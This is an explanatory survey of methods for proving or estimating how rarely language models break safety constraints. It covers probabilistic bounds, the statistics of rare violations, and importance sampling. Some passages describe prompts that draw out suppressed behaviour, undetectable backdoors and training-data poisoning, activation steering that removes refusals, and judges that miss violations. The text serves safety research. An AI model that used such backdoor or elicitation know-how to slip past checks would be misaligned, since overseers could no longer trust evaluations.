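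The best possible order for this kind of search is to expand the most probable unfinished text first. A text cannot be more probable than its beginning, so any search that stops at a given tolerance must have expanded every unfinished text more probable than that tolerance. BEAVER expands only those texts. To save memory, it also drops very unlikely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved, which keeps the bounds valid but widens the gap between them.

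### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with published weights, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters: two from the Qwen3 family, one from Qwen2.5, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. They gave each model 300 prompts in each of three tasks. They added instructions to every prompt to try to provoke a violation, so the results show how the models behave under pressure, not in ordinary use.

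A prompt counted as "risky" if BEAVER proved that the model's probability of complying was below 90%, and "safe" if it proved that the probability was at least 90%. The counts below are totals across all five models.

| Task | Judge | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a person's email address | List of 3,294 leaked addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 3.5 seconds |
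| Continue a piece of C or C++ code | Pattern rules for insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 133 seconds |
| Continue a provocative sentence | Toxicity classifier | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 123 seconds |

The times are for running 32 prompts at once on one high-end graphics processor, or two for Llama. In all, BEAVER proved 2,329 of the 4,500 cases risky and 1,073 safe. The models differed most on toxicity, where the two Qwen3 models accounted for 216 of the 218 safe results.

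On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as did a method that drew random responses and added up their probabilities, even though BEAVER ran the models less often. Random drawing wastes runs on repeated responses, which add nothing to the total.

A model that gave a forbidden answer to one request in ten could still count as "safe" here, which is far weaker than a hard constraint requires. BEAVER's upper bound on violations can in principle go lower. Having an upper bound is an advantage over the method in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), which can prove that a model produces harmful text at least a certain fraction of the time but gives no upper bound.

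However, lowering the upper bound takes many more model runs. On the coding task, Wadhwa and colleagues reduced the tolerance for the smallest model from 0.01 to 0.0001. The average number of runs per prompt rose from about 220 to about 6,100, while the average unresolved probability fell only from 0.39 to 0.15. If the same trend continued, reducing the unresolved probability to one in a million would take roughly 10²² runs per prompt. This extrapolation is crude, and prompts with few plausible responses need far fewer runs. The email task needed only 15 to 26 because the response is little more than an address.

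Refusals, which a trained constraint should produce, are among the harder cases to verify. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They kept each sample of reasoning fixed and computed bounds for the answer that followed. On the toxicity task, one model's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse 301 times. BEAVER proved the answer risky in nine of these cases and safe in only one. It left the other 291 undecided, although most of those answers may have been adequate refusals. A model can word a refusal in many ways, and each wording may be too improbable for BEAVER to reach before it stops.

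### What a BEAVER proof holds fixed

Each proof applies to one prompt. Changing a single word changes the model's probabilities, so BEAVER has to be run again. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger collection, to estimate how common risky prompts are in it. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email collection are risky for each of the five models. The bounds for each prompt are proved, but the estimate for the collection is statistical, and it doesn't cover kinds of prompts that the collection lacks.

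BEAVER also relies on a fixed judge. In the toxicity task, it proves how often a classifier would reject the model's responses, which may differ from how often they are toxic. If a judge for biological weapons failed to recognise a dangerous answer, BEAVER would count that answer's probability as compliant. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and point out that ordinary tests depend on the same judges. For the code task, they also assume that once a completion matches a rule for insecure code, no later text can fix it.

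BEAVER also treats a response as finished once it reaches 32 tokens, so a violation that would begin later doesn't count. Thirty-two tokens are enough for an insult or a line of bad code, but useful help with a weapon would probably take many more. The tree grows exponentially with response length, which Wadhwa and colleagues name as the main obstacle to extending the method.

The bounds also assume sampling at temperature 1 and access to the model's exact probabilities. A developer has this access to its own models, but outsiders have it only if the developer publishes the weights. Even with this access, the probabilities from the researchers' server varied slightly between runs, so a result very close to the threshold could change.

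### Prompts that bring out a suppressed behaviour

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any positive probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts will bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it would then not protect against someone who chooses the prompt carefully.

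The theorem treats the model as a mixture of a good component and a bad one, which shows the unwanted behaviour and has a small weight, α. It also assumes that the two are distinguishable, meaning that however long the prompt already is, there is a further sentence that the bad component is more likely to produce than the good one. By Bayes' rule, adding each such sentence shifts the odds towards the bad component. If α is one in a million and each sentence doubles the odds, they are about even after 20 sentences and about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad component after 30. Training that made α a million times smaller would only force an attacker to add about 20 more sentences.

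The theorem applies only to models that satisfy the assumption about the two components, so it does not show that prompts can bring any behaviour out of any model. It is not enough that sampling gives every text a positive probability, because the random program described earlier does the same and no prompt has any effect on it. It is not known whether a model with a well-trained constraint still contains a component that breaks the constraint and that prompts can strengthen. Wolf and colleagues cite jailbreaks, prompts that made ChatGPT ignore its rules, as a large-scale demonstration. Those cases show that prompts could undo the training of that time, but not that every future training method will leave such a component behind.

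Defences also remain possible under the theorem. It proves that the prompts exist, but not that anyone can find them in a reasonable time. The necessary length depends on α and on how far each sentence shifts the odds, so a strict limit on prompt length could rule them out in some cases. A filter outside the model could also block a response the model had generated.

### Exceptions that no inspection can find

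A dishonest developer might train a model with a backdoor, so that it keeps a constraint except when the input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that inspectors cannot always find one.

A proof shows that whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor that inspectors can't detect with a feasible amount of computing if they can only send the model inputs and look at its outputs. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, meaning that nobody can forge one without the secret key. Much of the internet's security depends on the same assumption. An inspector could run any practical number of tests on such a model without learning whether it had a hidden exception to the prohibition.

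In the other result, the inspector has the complete model, including its weights and training data. For certain learning methods based on random features, a backdoor can remain undetectable even then. The developer can use the agreed method and data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers used in training.

These theorems cover only classifiers, and the result for inspectors with full access applies only to particular learning methods, which are much simpler than the training of a language model. The theorems also assume that someone plants the backdoor on purpose, so a developer who trains its own model and trusts its staff has less reason to worry about them than a government that has to approve a model from a foreign company. But they do rule out a general test that could certify any model from any source as free of hidden exceptions.

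Many known backdoors in language models come from poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples with chosen labels into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels cannot keep the backdoor's trigger condition secret in the way that a cryptographic key is secret. Training can install the condition only if it can learn it from the labelled examples, so a defender who has as many examples can repeat the process and recover the condition.

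Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn. The proof doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers, as in the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues. It also covers only recovering a backdoor's condition, not discovering that a backdoor exists. To recover the condition, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an inspector who has never seen the model break its constraint doesn't have.

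## What a test with no observed violations shows

A developer who has no proof covering every prompt can test the model on a sample. Testers collect prompts, run the model on them and count the responses that break the constraint. They use this count to estimate the violation rate, which is the probability that the model breaks the constraint when responding to a prompt drawn at random from a stated population. This population, called the reference distribution, might be last month's requests to a chatbot or a collection of questions about dangerous pathogens, and the same model can have very different violation rates on the two.

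A test of a well-trained constraint often finds no violations, but a longer test might have found one. It is therefore more useful to work out how high the violation rate could be before a test with no violations would be surprising than to estimate the rate as zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose the violation rate is p and testers draw n prompts independently from the reference distribution. Each response complies with probability 1 − p, so all n comply with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The rate at which a clean test has only a 5% chance is the solution of

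(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the true violation rate is above 3/n, more than 95% of such tests would find at least one violation. This makes 3/n an upper 95% confidence bound, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

If 10,000 tests find no violation, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 violations over a billion uses. A clean result is about 20 times as likely at a rate near zero as at 3 in 10,000. But it is almost as likely at one in a million as at a rate near zero, and one in a million would still mean 1,000 violations over a billion uses.

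Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had several OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 public conversations. They note that an event must occur at a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size.

The same calculation gives the number of tests a developer needs for a target rate:

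| Target rate | Tests needed if none finds a violation | Tests needed if one does | Violations in a billion uses at the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 30,000 | 47,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 300,000 | 470,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 3 million | 4.7 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 30 million | 47 million | 100 |
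| 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 300 million | 470 million | 10 |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, because 4.6 replaces the 3. Lowering the target rate tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

A model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true violation rate is one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million tests without a violation. A model with a rate of one in ten million would still fail about a quarter of the time.

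To show that a deployment of N uses should produce fewer than one violation on average, a developer needs 3/n to be below 1/N, so the number of clean tests, n, must be more than three times the number of uses. A chatbot that gives a billion responses a day would need more than a trillion clean tests to cover one year. Some researchers use faster estimators, which draw on more information than a count of violations.

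### When the test finds a few violations

The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of plausible rates when k of the n responses are violations. Its upper end, U, is the rate at which a test would have only a 2.5% chance of finding k violations or fewer:

the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i responses out of n. The lower end is the rate at which a test would have a 2.5% chance of finding k or more violations. If k is zero, the lower end is zero.

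The Clopper-Pearson interval is called "exact" because it uses the true probability of each possible number of violations. The more familiar method approximates these probabilities with a bell curve, which fails for rare events. After a test with no violations, it gives an interval from zero to zero. Over many tests, at least 95% of Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true violation rate, whatever that rate is.

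For 10,000 tests, the results are:

| Violations found | 95% interval, per 10,000 responses | Upper 95% bound alone, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 17.0 |

The last column puts the whole 5% at the upper end, which suits a developer who only wants to know how high the violation rate could be. When there are no violations, its equation becomes the one used to derive the rule of three.

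A first violation raises the upper bound only from 3.0 to 4.7.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem decades ago when computers began to fly aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

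Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one. A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

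They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the aircraft requirement once they had removed 23 bugs. Waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The exception doesn't apply to a flight-control computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second. It partly applies to a language model, because a developer can run many prompts in parallel. But a service that gives a billion responses a day handles more than 11,000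 every second, so the violation rate per response must be extremely low to keep the number of violations per year tolerable.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking how long a system will keep working after a clean test. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, they derived

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t),

where t₀ is the length of the test. The chance of another clean period as long as the test is therefore only 50%. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another million is about one in a thousand. The equivalent formula for separate responses, if every violation rate is equally likely at the start, is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1) for m further responses. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of a billion more responses without a violation is about 1 in 100,000.

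The best-known application of the rule of three is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), used the 2013 record of human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as its benchmark. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do at least as well. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, if it matched the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

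Testing works for failures that are fairly common, such as injuries in car crashes. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that a few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

Safety rules in other industries reflect these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe British guidelines for nuclear plants under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers must use separate mechanisms to provide any further safety required.

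### What prior evidence adds

The 95% in the rule of three means that if a model's violation rate were above the bound, a test of that length would find a violation at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which is what most people want to know. Bayesian statistics gives that probability by using Bayes' rule to combine the test result with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate was before the test.

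A strong enough prior can make a short test seem to show more than it does. Littlewood and Strigini imagined an engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. They found that the engineer must already have given it a 46% chance before the test under one plausible-looking prior, and a 49.9% chance under another, so the test added at most four percentage points.

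Few engineers could defend a complete prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method, later called conservative Bayesian inference, that requires only part of one. The engineer states a few beliefs, for instance "I am 90% confident that the rate is no higher than g". Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer, so the conclusion holds for all of them.

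Suppose the engineer wants to show that the rate is no higher than b, where b is larger than g, and has a prior confidence of c in the stricter goal g. After n clean tests, the worst prior puts the probability c at exactly g, and the remaining 1 − c just above b, where a bad system is hardest to expose. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that the rate is no higher than b is then at least

c(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ].

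*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to driverless cars, with the goal of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An engineer who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is as safe as a human driver. An engineer who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

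Suppose a model trained to keep a prohibition violates it either once in a million responses or once in 100 million. A developer who starts out 90% confident in the lower rate needs about 755,000 tests without a violation to become 95% confident in it. A developer who starts at 50% needs almost 3 million, about the same as under the rule of three, and one who starts at 10% needs about 5.2 million.

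The savings depend on the test recording no failures. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the car has caused one death. The engineer with 90% prior confidence then needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles, while a conventional prior that treats all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. The partial prior requires more miles because it allows that a car which meets the goal might be almost perfect, and such a car would be very unlikely to cause a death.

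Testing also cannot support any bound stricter than g. The engineer has stated a belief only about g, so the worst prior always leaves open the possibility that the rate is exactly g.

The engineer must also justify the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, with similar proofs, turned out to be free of safety faults. For a car, some of the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified by conventional methods. Language model developers have no comparable record of trained constraints with violation rates near one in 100 million. Without such a record, a prior confidence of 90% is mostly an opinion, and the rule of three is safer to use.

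### Near-copies and mixed conditions

The simple bound assumes that the tests are independent. Testers often break this assumption when they produce many variants of a small number of prompts. Suppose they write 100 prompts and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, the 10,000 tests give only 100 independent results. The upper bound is then 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000.

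In practice the versions may agree only partly. A standard formula from survey sampling divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions per prompt and r measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 to 1. With 100 versions and an r of just 0.1, the 10,000 tests are worth about 917, and the bound rises to about 33 in 10,000. The testers can't estimate r from a clean test, because every result is the same. They need evidence from elsewhere, such as an earlier model that did violate the constraint. (Similar prompts do no harm if the testers draw them at random from a population that really contains many similar prompts.)

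In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extended conservative Bayesian inference to cases where an engineer suspects that test results are correlated. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless. In other cases, a long run without failures eventually lowers the engineer's confidence in the system, and a test with some failures can leave more confidence than one with none. This happens because a run of successes has two possible explanations. The system may be reliable, or it may be unreliable with results that tend to repeat, so that a run that started by luck continued. The second explanation can become more plausible as the run gets longer, unless the engineer had good reason to reject it before testing.

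A single rate also hides differences between conditions. Popov (2025) points out in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that a mile on a quiet motorway and a mile in city traffic carry different risks. Using invented examples, he shows that calculations based on one overall rate can be too optimistic, even when they use conservative Bayesian inference. His alternative model gives each condition its own rate and treats the mix of conditions as uncertain. Under this model, driving without an accident can raise the predicted accident rate, for example if it shows that difficult conditions are more common than the assessor had thought.

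Suppose that only 10 of 10,000 randomly drawn prompts concern dangerous pathogens, and that the model answers all 10,000 without a violation. At 95% confidence, the violation rate across all prompts is at most 3 in 10,000, but the rate on pathogen prompts could be as high as 26%. The overall bound holds as long as users keep sending the same mix of prompts. If someone sends only pathogen prompts, the 26% bound applies instead. If that person also words the prompts to defeat the constraint, neither bound applies.

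### A model that changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The violation rate can change when developers retrain the model, edit the standing instructions that accompany each prompt, or change how the program selects tokens.

Even small doubts about a new version greatly increase the testing it needs. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has completed the 69 million clean miles and then receives an update. The old miles still count in full if the engineer is certain that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, but with only 99% certainty, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own.

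Fixing a violation also changes the model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure. A developer who trains the model on the prompt that caused a violation and then repeats the same test learns even less than usual from finding no violations, because the model may have learned to refuse those prompts while behaving the same or worse on others. A fair test needs newly drawn prompts, and the count of prompts without a violation must restart from zero.

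### False alarms

The count of violations also depends on the judge, which is usually another model because people can't read millions of responses. The judge can flag harmless responses and miss real violations.

Suppose the true violation rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 10,000. In a million responses, the expected numbers are:

real violations: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

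false alarms: 999,999 × 1/10,000 ≈ 100

Even if the judge catches the real violation, about 99% of its flags are wrong. A tester who counted every flag as a violation would overstate the violation rate about a hundredfold.

Subtracting the expected number of false alarms can't reveal a single real violation, because the actual number typically varies by chance by about ten in either direction. The tester would also have to know the false-alarm rate to within 1%, which requires a large separate study.

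Human review works much better here because reviewers need to read only the 101 or so flagged responses out of a million. If they recognise the real violation and clear the rest, the tester has found one violation in a million responses, and the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per million. But a billion responses would produce about 100,000 false alarms to review, and judging whether a page of biology would help someone build a weapon takes an expert.

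### Missed violations

Reviewing only the flagged responses doesn't find the violations that the judge missed. If the judge catches a fraction s of real violations, a test with no flags supports an upper bound of only 3/(s × n) on the violation rate, so a judge that catches half of them doubles the bound. If the judge can't recognise some kind of violation, such as instructions hidden in a code, the test gives no information about that kind, however long it runs.

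If reviewers check a random sample of 10,000 unflagged responses and find no missed violations, the rule of three implies that the rate of missed violations could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. That is 300 times the one-in-a-million rate in the example. To rule out misses at the one-in-a-million rate, they would have to read about 3 million responses, and the automatic judge was used to avoid that much reading.

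An easier way to test the judge is to give it known violations. If it catches all 300 examples, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This figure applies only to violations like the examples, and the violations a judge misses in practice are likely to be ones nobody thought to include. If the prohibition covers biological weapons, the testers would also have to write or collect 300 pieces of dangerous advice.

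Results also depend on what the judge can see. Sheahan and Carroll used a language model as their judge and compared its results with rates measured in real use. When they hid the tested model's written reasoning from the judge, the average error grew only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled for cases in which a model concealed its uncertainty.

Adding a second judge to check for violations helps much only if the two judges rarely fail together, which testers can't assume. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separate teams wrote 27 versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails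 on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

Language models used as judges may share blind spots for the same reason, and also because developers train them in similar ways. Sheahan and Carroll compare models from several companies and acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might score OpenAI's own models too leniently. They repeated the comparison with a different judge, and the ranking barely changed. But the second judge was also an OpenAI model, so the repeat would not have revealed any leniency the two shared.

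## Estimating violation rates too low to count directly

Many tests send each prompt to a model once, but a model that picks its tokens at random may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this happens. They took 313 harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT collection, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They sent these requests, without jailbreaks, to five small models with published weights. Each model responded to each request once by greedy decoding and then 10,000 times by random sampling.

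| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the number rose from one request to 56. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after each model had answered every request about 1,000 times.

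The judge was a small language model that scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. One response that scored 0.75 warned that fake passports are illegal and then described how people make them. False alarms could inflate the last column, because a judge that wrongly flagged 1 refusal in 10,000 would by itself mark about 63% of the requests as harmful. The judge can't have been that unreliable on every model, since it flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Many of the requests concern ordinary misconduct, such as posting fake reviews of a rival bar, and developers may train their models much harder against helping with weapons.

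With more than 3 million responses per model, the experiment could detect elicitation probabilities only down to about 1 in 10,000.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a model violates a constraint in 1 in 10,000 responses to a certain prompt. A tester who draws 500 responses should expect 500 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.05 violations. About 95% of the time, the tester will see none. If the tester sees one, the estimated rate will be 1 in 500, 20 times too high.

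Importance sampling gets more information from the same 500 responses. The tester draws them from a substitute, a version of the model that violates the constraint more often, and then corrects for the difference:

estimated probability = (1/k) × the sum of p(x) ÷ q(x) over the violating responses x

Here k is the number of responses, p(x) is the probability that the original model writes the text x, and q(x) is the probability that the substitute does. Compliant responses add nothing to the sum. If the substitute is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write a violating text, that text turns up 2,000 times as often but counts for 1/2,000 each time, so the two effects cancel.

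For example, suppose that the substitute violates the constraint in 20% of its responses and makes every violating text 2,000 times as likely. About 100 of the 500 responses are then violations, each with a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate is

(1/500) × 100 × 1/2,000 = 10⁻⁴.

The typical error is about 9%. A direct count would need 1.25 million responses to be as precise.

Real substitutes do worse because they make some violating texts far more likely and others only slightly so. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

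(typical error ÷ true probability)² = (1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the substitute's responses that are violations. D is zero if the substitute makes every violating response more likely by the same factor, and it grows as the factors become more uneven. A tester can raise r by making the substitute less safe, but this tends to raise D as well. Each weight is a product of probability ratios, one per token, so small differences between the two models also build up over a long response. If the original is 5% more likely than the substitute to choose each token of a 200-token response, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

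Angell and colleagues make their substitute by activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. They average these numbers over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusal, and removing part of it makes the model refuse less. To keep the substitute close to the original, they can blend the two models' probabilities at each token and switch back to the original after a chosen number of tokens, so that every later token has a ratio of exactly 1. They use an automatic search on a tenth of the requests to set the strength of the steering, the blend and the switching point.

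The resulting estimates matched counts from 10,000 responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues report that 500 responses are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts, and it helped most when the fault was rare.

The check at 10⁻⁴ is weak, though. At that rate, 10,000 responses contain one violation on average, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000. The comparison also left out requests with a count of zero, which would occur 37% of the time at a true rate of 10⁻⁴. The check is much better at 10⁻³, where the count would average ten violations. There is no check far below 10⁻⁴, where one of the published estimates falls (5 × 10⁻¹², for Phi-4).

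That estimate applies to a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, reword the request 25 times without trying to defeat the training. One rewording had an estimated probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times as high. Direct tests on 100 of the requests supported the general pattern. With 100 responses to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimate.

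An elicitation probability for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the violation rate over a whole population of prompts. To estimate that rate, a tester has to repeat the procedure on many prompts from the reference distribution and average the results. (Angell and colleagues also use such a set to forecast the worst prompt among those still unseen, which takes further assumptions.)

### Violations that the substitute rarely produces

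The formula is correct on average over all the responses the substitute could write, but a test contains only a few of them. Suppose that a model can violate its constraint in two ways. It gives a plain answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵ and an answer disguised as fiction with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which makes 10⁻⁴ in total. The substitute gives plain answers 20% of the time but disguised ones only once in 100,000 responses. A test with 500 responses then has two likely results:

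| Violations in the test | Share of tests | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 plain answers | 99.5% | 10⁻⁵, ten times too low |
| About 100 plain answers and one disguised answer | 0.5% | 0.018, 180 times too high |

The two results average out to the true rate, but a tester usually runs the test once. The tester can't see the mistake in the usual result, because all the weights are equal and the calculated margin of error is only about 9%, the same as in the ideal case. Blending in some of the original model doesn't remove the problem. The numbers would be the same if the substitute never disguised an answer and one response in nine came from the original.

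Yang and colleagues warn that a tester cannot tell from the observed weights whether the substitute covers unobserved violations. They add that the measurements can be least reliable where the coverage is worst.

A large overestimate is less of a danger. Estimates can't be negative, and their long-run average equals the true probability, so by Markov's inequality an estimate can be 20 times the true value or more in at most 5% of tests. This holds however badly the tester chose the substitute. If the judge is right, an estimate of 10⁻⁴ gives 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁶. No similar rule limits how far an estimate can fall below the true value. Importance sampling can therefore provide good evidence that a model breaks its constraint too often, but a low estimate does not establish that it breaks the constraint rarely enough. BEAVER's bounds and the rule of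 three do give upper limits, but they require many more runs of the model.

A better substitute makes an underestimate less likely. In Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, a program changes the original model's weights in small steps to make violations more common. Violations are too rare at first to guide the training, so the program uses a score that rises before any violation has occurred. For an AI agent that might gain special permissions and then delete important data, the score could reflect the probability that the agent writes a delete command. A penalty discourages the substitute from concentrating on the few violations that are easiest to find. The score may also be high for some harmless texts, which wastes responses but does little other damage. If the score is low for a whole class of violations, the substitute will miss them despite the penalty.

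Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 rare events with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Some of the events were appearances of particular tokens. The researchers had independent estimates of the events' probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the computation used to train the substitute. With 128 responses per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the reference value.

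### Random prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier introduced the problem for language models in a different form, where the prompt is random and the response to each prompt is fixed. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such estimates to prevent behaviour so harmful that it must not happen even once. Training alone may not make such behaviour rare enough, because a model can receive many more inputs in use than it did in training. If a developer could estimate the probability of the behaviour, it could train the model to lower the estimate.

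They used language models with one, two and four layers and eight sources of random text, such as English words or pieces of Python code in random order. The rare event was that the model's most likely next token would be a particular unlikely one. For every model and source, they first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find out how often each token came up. They then chose 256 tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. (At 10⁻⁹, even the long count contains only about four occurrences.)

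Two of the methods used importance sampling on the prompts. They favoured input tokens that raised the model's score for the target token, then weighted the results to undo this preference. Such methods are likely to return zero if they can't find a prompt that produces the target. Two other methods recorded the model's activations or scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare event, so they didn't need to find such a prompt. The better of these two split each record into two parts and assumed that the parts vary independently. It could then combine any first part with any second part, which turned 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

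Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, but ARC is still more interested in extrapolation from internal numbers, because a search sometimes has no realistic chance of success. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. A search can't feasibly find an input with a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability. A hidden exception with a cryptographic trigger, as in the backdoor theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues, would defeat a search for the same reason. ARC's extrapolation methods are at an early stage, and Wu and Hilton accept that their setting is unrealistic, since a simple filter could block any single token that worried a developer.

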